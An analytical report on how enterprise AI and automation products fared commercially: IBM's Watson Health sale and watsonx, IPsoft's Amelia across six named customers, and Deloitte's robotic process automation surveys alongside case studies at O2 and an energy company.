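IBM began selling Watson for Genomics in October 2016 and dropped it at the end of 2020. Lohr says it was not useful or flexible enough to succeed commercially. The two studies had found it fast and mostly accurate, so a narrow task and sound technology were not enough. IBM also needed enough hospitals to pay for it, and neither study measured whether they would.

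### What IBM bought for Watson Health and what it sold

IBM set up Watson Health as a separate business in 2015 and, by Lohr's account, spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and diagnostic images. AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* names four of them: Merge Healthcare, which made medical-imaging software; Phytel, which helped clinics manage the health of whole groups of patients; Explorys, which analysed health data; and Truven Health Analytics. IBM meant the purchases to give Watson data to learn from, and they also brought in customers who had never bought a product called Watson.

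Grant and Giles (2021), in *IBM Is Said to Consider Sale of Watson Health Amid Cloud Focus*, put the unit's revenue at about $1 billion a year and said it was not profitable. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health-data and software products to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, for $1,065 million. IBM did not publish their revenue, but its accounts contain it. Before the sale, the company moved these products out of its Software division and into a category called "Other", then restated its 2021 figures to match. IBM (2022) confirmed that the move affected nothing else. The revenue therefore appears twice, once as a drop and once as a rise:

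| 2021 revenue, $ million | As first reported | As restated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 24,141 | 23,426 | −715 |
| Other | 404 | 1,119 | +715 |
| IBM total | 57,350 | 57,350 | 0 |

The first column comes from IBM's 2021 annual report and the second from the next year's. There is no published explanation for the difference from the $1 billion estimate, but that estimate was for the whole unit, and BNN Bloomberg (2022) describes the deal as a sale of part of it.

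Francisco Partners paid $1,065 million, about one and a half times the products' annual revenue. IBM recorded a pre-tax gain of $258 million over the products' book value, which was about $800 million by then. But the sale price was roughly a quarter of the $4 billion IBM had paid for the companies it acquired. That comparison is rough because IBM had earned revenue from those companies for several years and the sale included some products from outside those purchases.

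The $715 million also affects whether IBM met its 2018 target of $1 billion a year. If the acquired companies' sales count as Watson revenue, IBM may well have met the target or come close, mainly by buying companies that already had customers. There is no public revenue figure for only the software descended from the quiz-show machine, so we can't tell whether that software met the target by itself.

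Francisco Partners renamed the business Merative. Its announcement (Francisco Partners, 2022) lists six product families, including MarketScan, a database of insurance claims; Micromedex, a drug reference for clinicians; Merge's imaging software; and software for running government benefit programmes. MarketScan and Micromedex came from Truven, according to MrWeb. Merge is also older than Watson Health. In 2026 Merative celebrated the fourteenth annual award for Merge's heart-monitoring software, so the first must date from 2013 or earlier. The sale did not include Watson's general AI software, and IBM told Bloomberg that it "remains committed to Watson".

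In 2026 Merative was still selling the Truven, Merge and Micromedex lines, along with the benefits software, now called Cúram. Its Truven business had bought Springbuk, which sells health analytics to employers, in September 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2025), Springbuk's lawyers. Truven claimed that its MarketScan database had data on more than 300 million people, but that is a running total, and the number currently covered is 95 million. Truven has added an AI tool for exploring the database (Truven, 2026), and Perplexity, an AI search company, has licensed part of Micromedex's drug information. Watson Health's most durable assets have been its records and reference works, which newer AI products now use.

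### Watson Assistant and the 140 million uses

IBM kept the less glamorous part of Watson. By 2021 the name covered a set of tools for building applications that automate routine work. The best known was Watson Assistant, a virtual agent for customer service, which the large American health insurer Anthem used to answer customers' enquiries. The technology had also improved. At Lohr's request, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared Watson with services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standard language tasks, such as identifying names or judging the tone of a sentence. Watson did as well as the others and sometimes better.

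IBM's claims of 40,000 customers that year and 140 million uses a month covered all Watson products. That averages 3,500 uses per customer per month, or around 115 a day. IBM did not define a "use". If it meant one message in a conversation, and a conversation took ten messages, the average customer's software handled 350 conversations a month, about as many calls as a small call centre might take in a day.

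As with UiPath's revenue per customer, a few very large buyers could account for much of this average. If 100 companies like Anthem accounted for half of the total, they would average 700,000 uses a month each, and everyone else would average about 1,750.

The growth in monthly uses is more informative than the total. Uses had risen about fourteenfold in two years, from about 10 million, while the number of customers had a little more than doubled in four. Most of the growth must therefore have come from heavier use per customer, as one would expect if pilots were turning into routine service. The count is IBM's own, but unless IBM changed how it counted, this growth is the best sign in the record that part of Watson reached production at many companies.

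### watsonx and the agents IBM sells now

In 2023 IBM relaunched its AI software as watsonx, built around large language models, and Watson Assistant became part of it. In that year's letter to shareholders, IBM called watsonx its flagship AI platform and reported total revenue of $61.9 billion. The $10 billion Rometty had hoped for by then would have been about 16% of that.

IBM now prefers to cite its generative AI "book of business", which it put at more than $12.5 billion by the end of 2025. This is the cumulative total of business won since IBM began counting, including contracts that customers will pay for over several years. If the count began with watsonx in mid-2023, it averages about $5 billion a year, compared with IBM's total revenue of $67.5 billion in 2025. Annual revenue from this business was probably lower than that average. Even so, the amounts are far larger than anything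 IBM reported for Watson at the same age.

The results IBM (2026) published in October still have no line for watsonx or for AI. Software revenue rose 8% to $7.8 billion for the quarter. The data business within software grew by 19%, but part of that growth came from acquisitions, on which IBM had spent $11.4 billion during the year, including the purchase of Confluent, a data company. IBM's finance chief said AI-related work made up about 30% of consulting revenue, or roughly $1.6 billion in the quarter, according to 鲍 (2026), *IBM三季度软件收入增长8%撑起业绩，AI咨询占比提升*, a Chinese financial news report. Total consulting revenue was flat, probably because AI projects were replacing older kinds of consulting work or being added to them without enlarging the total, an explanation the article also offers.

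IBM's current agents include Orchestrate, which coordinates AI agents across a company's systems, and Bob, which helps write and modernise software. *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Arvind Krishna, the chief executive, told investors that customers were moving from isolated deployments to AI "operating at enterprise scale". Phil Godwin, whose Dallas company resells IBM products, told Kovar that his customers with older IBM business computers were having "quite a bit of success" with Bob, but added, "We're not doing much with watsonx." His firm mainly sells hardware, so it is a poor sample of the market. Krishna counts Bob as part of watsonx, while Godwin seems to treat them separately, so a sale of Bob could support either man's statement.

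## IPsoft's Amelia: one product followed through its customers

IPsoft was a private company, so there are no annual reports to search for Amelia's revenue, as there are for Watson Health's. Its customers are a better source. Between 2016 and 2018, four banks, an insurance company and a London council publicly announced that they were using Amelia or were about to. Most later gave some account of how it went, in slides, interviews or entries for industry awards.

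### How Amelia handled a request

If an employee typed "I can't get into my computer" to the IT help desk, Amelia first tried to identify the request, a step the industry calls intent recognition. It then followed a process set up for that request, such as checking the employee's identity, unlocking the account and asking whether the login now worked. If it did not recognise the request, or had no process for it, it passed the conversation to a person. It stayed in the conversation to learn how to solve similar cases, according to the 2016 Computer Weekly article on SEB.

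IPsoft compared the way Amelia learned to the way a new employee learns, but people did much of the work. Credit Suisse began by drawing its help desk's ten main processes as flowcharts of yes/no questions, according to TechTarget's *An 18-month-old virtual agent at Credit Suisse gets its bearings*. FinTech Futures' *Virtual agent Amelia answers Credit Suisse’s call for tech support* reports that the bank also had to teach Amelia that a car park and a parking lot are the same thing. At SEB, Amelia proposed new dialogues based on conversations it had observed, and staff checked and adjusted them before they were used, according to Baseline. Developers of expert systems in the 1980s got less help from their software, but the method is recognisably similar.

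The company's claims went much further. SEB's announcement of its purchase described Amelia in IPsoft's terms: "Unlike any other virtual agent, Amelia understands the full context of the dialogue." Treasury Management International's *SEB announces introduction of virtual agent* dates the announcement to 6 October 2016 and includes a prediction by IPsoft's Chetan Dube that digital employees would change how banks manage their business. By January 2018, the second edition of IPsoft's customer brochure described Amelia's mission as "fully automating human-to-human interactions and process execution".

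Most published figures for Amelia are percentages, and they measure three different things. The recognition rate is the share of messages in which the software correctly identifies the request. Accuracy on trained content is the share of correct responses on subjects that staff have taught it. The resolution rate, which is similar to the containment rate, is the share of all requests that it settles by itself. Suppose a help desk gets 100 requests, 50 of them on subjects Amelia has been taught, and Amelia handles 80% of those correctly. Its accuracy on trained content is 80%, but its resolution rate is 40%. The resolution rate determines how much work the software takes over, and vendors published it least often.

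### SEB: a small service that lasted

SEB, one of Sweden's largest banks, began connecting Amelia to its IT help desk in early 2016. It limited the pilot to four types of request, which it chose for their volume, complexity and how well they would test the software. Mikael Andersson, who led the bank's IT strategy work, told Baseline there were "no best practices" to follow.

The most useful source on the results is *Aida and the journey to world-class service* (Lundin, 2018), a set of slides from January 2018 by an SEB employee. Aida was the bank's name for its version of Amelia. The 2016 pilot was for 600 employees, so the 700 users SEB reported after three weeks were roughly the whole pilot group, not 5% of eligible staff. The bank extended the service to all 15,000 employees in spring 2017.

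Locked accounts were the subject of 67% of the help-desk conversations and are among the simplest problems a help desk deals with. Users rated 90% of conversations good or very good, but Aida dealt with only 46% of 157 locked Windows accounts (about 72) and left the rest to someone else. The slides do not give the period covered.

The customer version went live quietly in December 2016, answering questions in Swedish on SEB's website under a notice that the chat was new and still in development. Computer Weekly had reported two months earlier that Amelia understood 20 languages, but SEB found that the Swedish language pack was not good enough to use and had to develop it further. Nicolas Moch, an SEB executive, wrote in an industry award entry (Constellation Research, *Nicolas Moch*, 2017) that Amelia was getting many of the test questions wrong just before the launch. Five days later the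 team had fixed the problem. Moch took this as proof of how fast the software could learn, and it was fast compared with ordinary IT projects, where corrections can take months.

SEB started with three kinds of customer question: how to become a customer, how to order an electronic ID and how to make a payment abroad. A year later Aida covered 12 areas of the bank's business, with 150 conversation flows and 400 prepared answers. It had also booked 33 meetings.

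Published figures for Aida's performance vary with the publisher. Lundin's slides put the share of customer questions Aida solved at 71%, with another 14% passed to an employee. The remaining 15% are unexplained, and some of those customers probably gave up. IPsoft's brochure of the same month gives 80% accuracy on trained content, and Moch's award-winning entry gives 90%. An undated sales sheet for Amelia describes it as "resolving more than 85%" of SEB's queries. Both Moch and the brochure give 85% as the recognition rate, so the sheet's figure may be the share of questions Amelia understood rather than the share it resolved. The bank's own 71% is the safest figure, and a good result for a virtual agent of the time.

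Aida had only about 200 customer chats a day, at a bank with more than a million customers. If it solved 71% of them, or 142 a day, and an employee would have needed ten minutes for each, it saved about 24 hours of work a day. That is the work of three or four people, minus the time of the unit SEB had set up to train it. There is no sign of rapid growth. Moch had reported 300 queries a day in 2017, and an undated vendor *Case Study* of SEB also gives about 300. The *Case Study* was written after the roll-out, since it counts 15,000 staff as users.

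SEB was still satisfied. Moch wrote that a password reset at the help desk had gone from 20 minutes to four. The project team had expected employees to resist, but found them keen to teach Aida new subjects. In 2018 the bank was planning further uses, and the later case study also mentions questions about human resources and life insurance. Aida reached production in two departments and stayed there for some years, and its users liked it, but it handled only a small part of the bank's customer service.

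### Nordnet: "satisfactory" and dropped

Nordnet, a much smaller Swedish online bank, began working with IPsoft in August 2017. In the last quarter of that year it started connecting Amelia to its customer support, where the software guided new customers through activating an account. Finextra's *Nordnet fires AI assistant Amelia* reports that the bank later extended Amelia to customer service. Nordnet ended the project in 2018.

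Peter Dahlgren, Nordnet's chief executive, gave budget as the reason for dropping Amelia. He said the bank had to concentrate on its most important AI projects and that the results with customers had been "satisfactory, even if they were not spectacular", according to Computer Weekly's *Nordnet drops AI assistant while SEB deepens collaboration*. He told the Swedish newspaper Dagens Industri that the response had been "ok but not overwhelming". A chief executive has reasons to be polite about a supplier he is leaving, but the explanation is believable, since Amelia had to be better than the other things Nordnet could do with the money.

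Nordnet published no numbers, so Amelia may have worked about as well there as at SEB. The Computer Weekly article attributes the banks' different outcomes to their size and budgets. Size would matter partly because a bank has to pay to build and maintain its conversation flows whether 20 or 200 customers a day use them, and SEB's 200 were already few for that amount of work. The same reasoning may not explain other abandoned projects.

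### Credit Suisse: the target came down

Credit Suisse put Amelia on its global IT help desk in December 2017 and announced it the following February. FinTech Futures, covering the announcement, reported that Amelia was "set to handle nearly half of all requests". IPsoft's brochure describes an unnamed financial company that is almost certainly the same bank, since both accounts mention 87% accuracy in the pilot and a plan to use Amelia on the trading floor. The brochure forecast that Amelia would handle 39% of all requests.

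By July 2018 Amelia was handling 13% of requests without human help, according to an analysis by the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences reported in finews.asia's *Credit Suisse*. The article gives the bank's target as 40% and its long-run aim as 70%. Jennifer Hewit, who ran the project, put the share at 20% in the bank's award entry that year, Constellation Research's *Jennifer Hewit*, with goals of 25% by the end of 2018 and a third in the medium term. The two results may come from different months or different ways of counting. Either way, the bank had reached a third to a half of its 40% target, and its new medium-term goal was below that target.

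Recognition improved much faster than resolution. Hewit released Amelia when it understood only 23% of what users typed, because she wanted real conversations to train it on. Her two accounts put the figure five months later at 83% and 85%. After 18 months it had reached 87%, and she did not expect much more. Amelia understood four requests in five but resolved one in five or fewer, probably for two reasons. It worked only in English text chat, while many employees still telephoned, and it could recognise problems that it had no process for fixing.

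finews.asia also reported that on some days Amelia did the work of 13 employees. Hewit's entry ties this figure to a single day, when 4,000 users lost access to an application and Amelia resolved 67% of the incidents by itself. An outage suits a virtual agent unusually well, since thousands of people have the same problem at once and it has the same solution. The entry also claims that the bank moved 80 support agents to more advanced work. If Amelia did the work of 13 people on its best day, it can't have replaced 80 on an ordinary one, so the bank must have made other changes too, or freed only part of each agent's time.

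In 2019 Hewit described reactions from the bank's 75,000 employees as "very mixed". People expected Amelia to do everything as soon as it appeared, and she had to explain why it couldn't. She had brought in a neuroscientist and a computational linguist to improve its conversation, and the bank later hired both full-time. No results after 2019 appear to be public, and UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023.

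### Allstate: helping the person on the phone

Allstate, an American insurer, gave Amelia to its call-centre employees rather than its customers. Employees typed questions to it while they had a customer on the line, and it took them through the procedure step by step. In some states, for example, only licensed staff may process a change of address, so Amelia would tell an unlicensed employee to pass the call to a licensed colleague. Carla Zuniga, a senior vice president, told PYMNTS that it also helped new staff learn the job.

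Allstate (2018) announced in May that it had begun testing Amelia the previous September and had since used it in more than three million customer conversations. IPsoft's brochure describes an unnamed Fortune 100 insurer with about 10,000 interactions a day, a rate consistent with the 250,000 calls that Allstate counted in January 2018. More than 75% of Allstate's call-centre employees used the software, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Using AI for Customer Experience at Allstate*. No other named customer is known to have used Amelia so heavily.

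Allstate also reported that the average call fell from 4.6 minutes to 4.2 and that the share of enquiries solved in the first call rose from 67% to 75%, according to ETCentric's *Allstate’s Digital Assistant ‘Amelia’ Now Helps Call Center Reps*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. If the gain applied to all 250,000 calls in January, the shorter calls saved 100,000 minutes, or about 1,700 hours. If each additional enquiry solved in the first call also avoided a second call, there were 20,000 fewer calls, which saved another 1,400 hours. At 150 working hours a month, the total is about 20 full-time jobs.

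This is a before-and-after comparison, and Allstate may have changed other things in the same months, such as training or staffing. It is still the best evidence of benefit from any of Amelia's named customers. The benefit came from making employees a little faster, which is much less than the promise of digital labour. Allstate planned to let Amelia talk to customers directly, but there is no public account of whether it did.

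### Enfield Council and BBVA: announcements without an outcome

Enfield, a borough of 330,000 people in north London, announced in June 2016 that it would use Amelia to help residents with planning rules, permits and licences. IPsoft said the service would start that autumn. Within days, Eichler (2016) wrote in the trade press article *Council first to adopt AI to deliver services* that the council "has deployed" Amelia, although the service was still only planned. James Rolfe, the council's finance director, told the Enfield Independent that he hoped to have it running by 2017 and that no call-centre staff would lose their jobs (*It will be like speaking to a person*). The council's opposition leader called the project a fad.

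The council missed the autumn date and a second one the following spring. Rocco Labellarte, its assistant director of IT, said the deployment had turned out to be extremely complex. The project had looked very advanced a year earlier, but he did not consider the technology "ready for primetime" and thought it would take another six to 18 months, according to UKAuthority's *Enfield joins Microsoft in citizenbot project*. By then the council was also working with Microsoft on a different virtual agent. Labellarte's colleague Nadira Hussein was more concerned with how the software would fit in with the council's old systems and how to make a business case for it.

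IPsoft's own case study, Amelia's *Enfield Council* (2017), reports that the software was still in user testing that November, answering planning questions from a limited group of residents. It had handled 2,300 queries in three months and recognised 98% of them. That is about 770 a month, compared with the 55,000 telephone calls the council took. The case study doesn't mention the delay and predicts that Enfield's "pioneering adoption" will set a trend. There is no public evidence that Amelia ever opened to all residents. In September 2025 the council's cabinet approved a new plan, Enfield Council's *A Digital Data and Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), to provide better services at lower cost, as it had hoped to do with Amelia nine years earlier.

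BBVA, a Spanish bank, tried Amelia in its Mexican contact centre, where it handled complaints and enquiries. According to FF News, the bank called the trial a success in 2018 and announced that it would expand its use of Amelia to other markets and to sales and advice. On its website, BBVA described the aim as automating the resolution of complaints.

IPsoft's brochure almost certainly describes the same trial, though it identifies the bank only as a "global banking group" with 70 million customers. Customers who wanted to dispute a card payment spoke to Amelia by phone in Spanish, and it opened a claim in the bank's systems. Amelia was handling 400 valid claims a month, and the goal was 40,000 to 50,000. The brochure also reports a 69% "abandon rate" as a good result, because Amelia was meant to turn away callers whose questions had nothing to do with cards. Some of those 69% may have been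 customers with a real dispute who hung up. There appears to be no later public figure for the number of claims, and no public account of the expansion.

The table places each customer at the furthest stage that published evidence supports.

| Customer | What it announced | Furthest stage shown | Last known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEB | Help desk and customer service, October 2016 | Production | Still in use after 2018, at about 200 to 300 customer queries a day |
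| Nordnet | Opening accounts, August 2017 | Pilot | Dropped in 2018 |
| Credit Suisse | Nearly half of IT help requests, February 2018 | Production | 13% to 20% of requests in 2018; in use in 2019, nothing published since |
| Allstate | Support for call-centre staff, May 2018 | Scale, with a before-and-after comparison | Nothing published on the plan to serve customers directly |
| BBVA | Customer service in several countries, 2018 | Pilot | Nothing published after about 400 claims a month |
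| Enfield Council | Planning and permits, June 2016 | Pilot | Still in testing in November 2017, nothing published since |

Three of the six customers got past the pilot. Nordnet is hard to classify because it had connected Amelia to a live service, but Dahlgren himself called this a test.

### The customers without names

Six customers who were willing to talk are a poor sample. The January 2018 brochure is a little better, because it describes 19 organisations, most of them anonymous, and gives the state of each project. Eight were using Amelia for routine work, counting a hotel group whose entry is ambiguous. The other 11 were still testing, piloting or planning more than three years after the launch, even though IPsoft had chosen the examples to impress buyers.

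Computer Weekly reported that Amelia had about 550 customers that year. If eight in 19 of them had reached production, the total would be around 230 organisations. The true figure was probably much lower, because brochures tend to feature projects that are going well and the 550 may include buyers of IPsoft's other software.

The strongest result in the brochure comes from a telecoms company with 107,000 employees, about 20,000 of them English speakers. Amelia was handling 83% of the English speakers' IT requests and had held more than 100,000 conversations. If they asked for help as often as everyone else, Amelia was handling about 16% of the company's requests, close to the figure for Credit Suisse. The company planned to add its 14,400 German employees next, but IPsoft did not name it, so outsiders cannot check whether it did.

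### The sale to SoundHound

IPsoft later renamed itself Amelia, after its product. By 2022, it was selling a "HyperAutomation Platform" that let employees reset a password, book a holiday or file an expense report by chatting (Amelia, 2022). The platform sent harder requests to a person, and IT teams still taught it by guiding it through each step of a process. Eight years after the product's launch, the tasks in the sales material were much the same as those SEB and Credit Suisse had started with.

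In March 2023 Amelia raised $175 million from investors led by BuildGroup and Monroe Capital. Seventeen months later SoundHound, an American maker of voice assistants for cars and restaurants, agreed to buy it for $80 million in cash and shares and to take on its debts, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoundHound acquires Amelia for $80M to expand its conversational voice AI solutions* (2024). The price was less than half of the total Amelia had raised, which was at least $189 million. The comparison may exaggerate investors' losses, because some of that money may have been loans that SoundHound took over.

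SoundHound expected Amelia to bring in more than $45 million a year in recurring revenue. The price, before debt, was about 1.8 times that figure, a slightly higher multiple than Francisco Partners had paid for IBM's health-data products. Recurring revenue on that scale implies that customers were renewing, and some of them must have been using Amelia for real work. At the time of the sale, SiliconANGLE named a selection of customers that included Fujitsu, a Las Vegas casino resort, a home-care company and a financial adviser. It did not name any of the six organisations that had publicly announced Amelia between 2016 and 2018.

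## Robotic process automation: counting firms and counting robots

Amelia's customers were trying to automate conversations. RPA, which automates clerical work, spread much further, and UiPath alone had many times more customers than Amelia. Deloitte surveyed companies about RPA six times between 2016 and 2022, so there is a record of how many got from a first test to large-scale use.

### How a robot copies an invoice

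Suppose a company approves its suppliers' invoices in a purchasing system and pays them from an accounting system, with no link between the two. A clerk reads each invoice on one screen and types it into the other. To hand this job to a robot, a developer sets out the clerk's steps:

1. Log in to the purchasing system with the robot's own user name and password.
2. Open the list of approved invoices and pick the first one not yet copied.
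3. Read the supplier number, invoice number, date and amount from their fields.
4. If the amount is over £10,000 or doesn't match the order, send the invoice to a clerk and go back to step 2.
5. Log in to the accounting system, open a new payment form, type in the four values and save.
6. Mark the invoice as copied and start on the next one.

*Robotic Process Automation* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015), a case study of a large European energy company, describes the same pattern with a loan application. The robot copies the applicant's social security number into a credit agency's system, reads the score, enters it in the lender's system and sends an approval notice if the rules allow.

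This is cheap to start because neither system has to change. The British mobile phone company Telefónica O2 tested RPA in 2010, according to *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015). Consultants from Blue Prism, an RPA vendor, took two weeks to set up robots for two simple jobs, one of which was moving a customer's number to a new SIM card. O2's IT department thought the company's existing process-management software could do the same, and automated two similar jobs in three weeks. But the costs were very different, and O2 expected ten processes to pay for themselves in ten months with RPA, compared with up to three years with the IT department's method.

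Most of that difference arose because the IT department's method needed software developers, whereas RPA needed only the back office's own process-improvement staff, who added nothing to that office's budget. Their time still had a value, so the comparison somewhat understates RPA's cost. But two of them, with no experience of automation, could work almost without help after about 12 weeks, and few other kinds of business software are that easy to learn to build with.

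The robot is cheap because it works through screens designed for people, and it breaks for the same reason. If a software update moves the invoice amount to another page or covers it with a pop-up message, the robot can't find it and stops. Someone then has to notice, change the instructions and test them. A rule change can do more damage. If the company lowers its limit for automatic payment to £5,000 and nobody tells the developer, the robot will keep paying £8,000 invoices without a clerk's check, and no error message will appear.

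Blue Prism's Neil Wright told Lacity and colleagues that older tools, which recorded a user's movements, "fell in a heap" if anybody touched the screen while they were running. RPA vendors promised sturdier tools, but the robots still needed attention. UiPath says one reason projects fail is that many companies expect robots to run without support once installed.

### What Deloitte's surveys counted

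In September 2017, Deloitte found that 53% of respondents had started with RPA. Another 19% planned to start within two years, which would bring the total to 72%. Deloitte said RPA would be nearly universal within five years if adoption continued at that rate. In the same survey, 3% of respondents had more than 50 robots, Deloitte's threshold for large-scale use.

The 53% is a generous count because it includes 30% of respondents who had "investigated the opportunity" or built a proof of value with one to five robots. A company that had only studied the idea could reasonably have put itself in that group. Another 12% were piloting six to ten robots. The remaining 11% had more than ten robots, including 8% with between 11 and 50.

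The table shows the whole series. "At scale" means more than 50 robots in the first three surveys and more than 50 automations in the later ones.

| Survey | Respondents | Unit counted | Started | At scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 143 | Robots | 45% | 0% |
| September 2017 | 424 | Robots | 53%, later given as 49% | 3% |
| June 2018 | 478 | Robots | 67% | 4% |
| May 2019 | 523 | Automations | 58%, later given as 48% | 8% |
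| Mid-2020 | 441 | Automations | 73% | 13% |
| 2021–22 | 479 | Automations | 71% | 13% |

Deloitte's *The robots are waiting*, the report on the 2018 survey, recalculates the 2017 results on 373 answers instead of 424, which lowers the share of firms that had started RPA to 49%. The press release, *Robotic roll-outs reap results* (2018), uses this lower figure and reports a rise of 18 percentage points in a year. The rise would have been 14 points with the original figure.

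Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* (2019) reported that 58% of the 523 executives surveyed had started automating: 38% had up to ten automations, 12% had 11 to 50 and 8% had more. Deloitte's 2020 report of the same name gave the 2019 share as 48%, which looks like a mistake, and ITPro's *Almost three-quarters of businesses now use automation technologies* repeated it. The press release for the 2020 survey, Deloitte's *Two thirds of business leaders used automation to respond to the impact* (2020), gives 58%. Deloitte's charts of barriers to automation also use 302 respondents for 2019, which seems to be the number that had started, and 302 is 58% of 523. The rise to 73% in 2020 was therefore 15 points rather than 25.

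The change of unit in 2019 matters more. Deloitte had asked about robots until then, but from 2019 it counted "automations", and *Number of organisations scaling automation doubles in 2019* (2019) gives machine learning and language processing as examples alongside robotics. The reported doubling from 4% to 8% therefore compares companies with more than 50 robots to companies with more than 50 automations of several kinds. Some of the growth was probably real, since the share rose again in 2020 with the unit unchanged, but it is impossible to tell how much of the doubling came from the new unit.

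The rise in the series from 3% in 2017 to 4% in 2018 could easily be chance, because it compares about 13 companies with about 19 from a different sample. The 13% in 2020 represented about 57 companies.

The samples probably over-represent adopters too. In 2020, 20% of respondents were heads of automation, a job that few companies without automation would have. If they all worked for companies that had started, excluding them would lower the share that had started from 73% to 66%.

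### The expectations against the later surveys

Deloitte expected adoption to reach 72% within two years, by September 2019, and to be near-universal by 2022. The May 2019 survey found 58%, and the figure passed 72% only in mid-2020, after the definition had widened. The seventh edition of the series, Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* (2021–22), surveyed 479 executives in 35 countries. Consultancy.uk's *Companies turn to automation to enable remote working* (2022) reports that 71% of them used automation and 13% used it at scale, the same share as in 2020. The seventh edition itself refers to a doubling since 2018, which would mean about 8% at scale, but that sentence is missing from the web version, Deloitte's *Organisations are getting closer to their digital ideal* (2022).

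Adoption of RPA alone may not have grown between Deloitte's last two surveys. In 2020 Deloitte reported that 78% of respondents had implemented RPA, but it had asked only the 320 who had started with automation, so the share of all 441 respondents was 57%. In 2021–22 it reported 74%. If it again asked only those who had started with automation, 341 companies this time, the share of the whole sample was 53%. The second survey had far more respondents from the Americas, so a real fall is unlikely, but there is no sign that adoption was approaching 100%.

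Deloitte's second forecast of near-universal use has the same problem. In November 2020, Deloitte expected 93% of businesses to be using robotics by 2023, but that 93% was also a share of the 320. If every company in that 93% had carried out its plans and no others had joined them, 67% of the sample would have been using robotics.

Deloitte was puzzled that so few companies had large numbers of robots, since respondents reported that RPA paid for itself in about a year. In 2018, 32% of respondents named "process fragmentation" as the biggest barrier. A company may believe it has one way of paying invoices when each office has its own forms, spreadsheets and exceptions, and a robot needs separate instructions for each variation. An unprepared IT department and the lack of a clear plan came next, at 17% each.

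Deloitte's planning figures in the same report suggest a simpler reason, that most remaining jobs were too small to be worth automating. Deloitte put the average value of automating one task at about $50,000 and estimated that building 100 automations a year takes about 20 developers and ten analysts. Those 100 automations are worth $5 million, or about $167,000 for each of the 30 people, which has to cover their pay, the licences, the servers and the repairs. The first few automations can pay very well because a company starts with the biggest jobs.

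Few companies seem to have checked the result. In 2020, half of those still piloting automation, and 36% of those further along, had not estimated how long it would take to pay for itself. Respondents were still usually satisfied. Deloitte headlined its 2018 press release with the claim that 95% of organisations using RPA reported better productivity, but the figure is the share of 81 respondents who found that productivity had met or exceeded their expectations, so it could include companies that had expected little improvement.

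### Fifty robots or fifty automations

Three case studies from 2015 show how much the choice of unit matters. Lacity and colleagues wrote the first two. Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015) wrote the third, about Xchanging, which ran back offices for other companies. The last column gives the number of transactions per robot.

| Company | Processes automated | Robots | Transactions a month | Transactions per robot |
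|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica O2 | 15 | More than 160 | 400,000 to 500,000 | About 2,500 to 3,100 |
| European energy company | About 25 | 300 | 1 million | About 3,300 |
| Xchanging | 14 | 27 | 120,000 | About 4,400 |

A "robot" at O2 was one Blue Prism licence, which can run one job at a time. When one licence can't keep up with a job, the company adds more, so 160 robots can be working on 15 processes. O2 and the energy company had both reached large scale by Deloitte's 2017 definition, but neither had by the 2019 definition if each process counts as one automation.

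That condition matters because companies divide up their work differently. O2 had about 60 core processes made up of some 400 smaller ones, or nearly seven each. If it had built a separate automation for each smaller process, its 15 processes would have contained about 100 automations, and O2 would have qualified again. Some companies also qualify under the new unit that the old one would have excluded, such as a firm with 60 small automations that each run for a few minutes a night on the same three robots.

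Counting robots is no better a measure of work done. Deloitte's 2017 report mentions a retail bank where about 150 robots did the work of at least 400 people, while a competitor needed around 500 robots to do the same amount of work. The competitor had planned its robots less well, but a count of robots would make it look more than three times as advanced.

The share of transactions that robots handle is the most useful measure of how deeply a company has adopted them. O2's robots handled about 35% of its back-office transactions in early 2015, roughly five years after the trial. The energy company's robots handled 20% to 25%, seven years after it first bought robots in earnest. Both were showcase customers, so a typical company that had "started" was presumably far behind them.

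### What the successful companies gained

O2 began its roll-out with 20 robots and expanded to 75, then to more than 160, with a team of three developers. For some processes, customers' waits fell from days to minutes, and calls from customers chasing their requests fell by more than 80% a year. During the trial, the robots worked so fast that O2's fraud team mistook them for an intruder and traced the activity to Wayne Butterfield, the head of the back office, who said he nearly lost his job.

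Much of the work had been going to an outsourcing company in India. Lacity and colleagues estimate that the company would have needed close to 500 people for O2's back office by 2015 without the robots, and it had about 250. The robots seem to have eliminated around 250 jobs or prevented them from being created. The company also answered nearly all of O2's emails and web chats and had about 900 people working for O2 in total, so it kept a large business with O2 despite losing part of the work.

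The financial return is less certain. Lacity and colleagues report 650% to 800% over three years. SSON's *RPA Yields 3-Year ROI of 800%*, a summary of the case, puts net benefits at £950,000. If both are right, O2 spent about £120,000 to £146,000, which is too little to pay three developers for three years, let alone buy 160 licences. The £950,000 may be the forecast from the 2010 trial, which was "nearly £1 million" over three years. The later journal article, *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), gives returns of up to 200% a year, or 600% over three years, a little below the original range.

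The energy company, which asked to remain anonymous, took longer. It first tried RPA in the mid-2000s with a handful of robots, and the project faded. In 2008 another division started again with ten. The company had 85 robots by 2012 and licensed 300 by 2014, with two people supervising them.

One of its early successes involved customers' meter readings. The computer rejected any reading lower than the previous one, because a drop suggests that the household has been supplying electricity to the grid, and 25 to 30 people sorted out the rejected readings by hand. The company gave the cases with clear rules to robots and left the rest to people, and planned to cut the team's work by about 60%, or 15 to 18 jobs. It expected to retire these robots when it installed a new company-wide system, but the new system also needed manual work, and the robots came back. This is one of the few documented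 examples of RPA surviving the replacement of the software underneath it.

Lacity and colleagues write that the company's projects brought a "200 percent reduction in costs". Costs cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean the 200% return within a year that they report elsewhere. The company also cut its backlog of late bills by more than two thirds, but it had hired hundreds of extra staff for the same purpose, and nobody could separate their effect from that of the automation.

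Blue Prism sponsored this research, and both companies used its software or were working with an RPA vendor that was glad to publicize them. The O2 paper opens with the results "to convince potential RPA adopters". The case studies include volumes, dates and some embarrassing episodes, so they are good evidence that RPA could do a large share of a big company's routine work for years, but they don't show how often it did.

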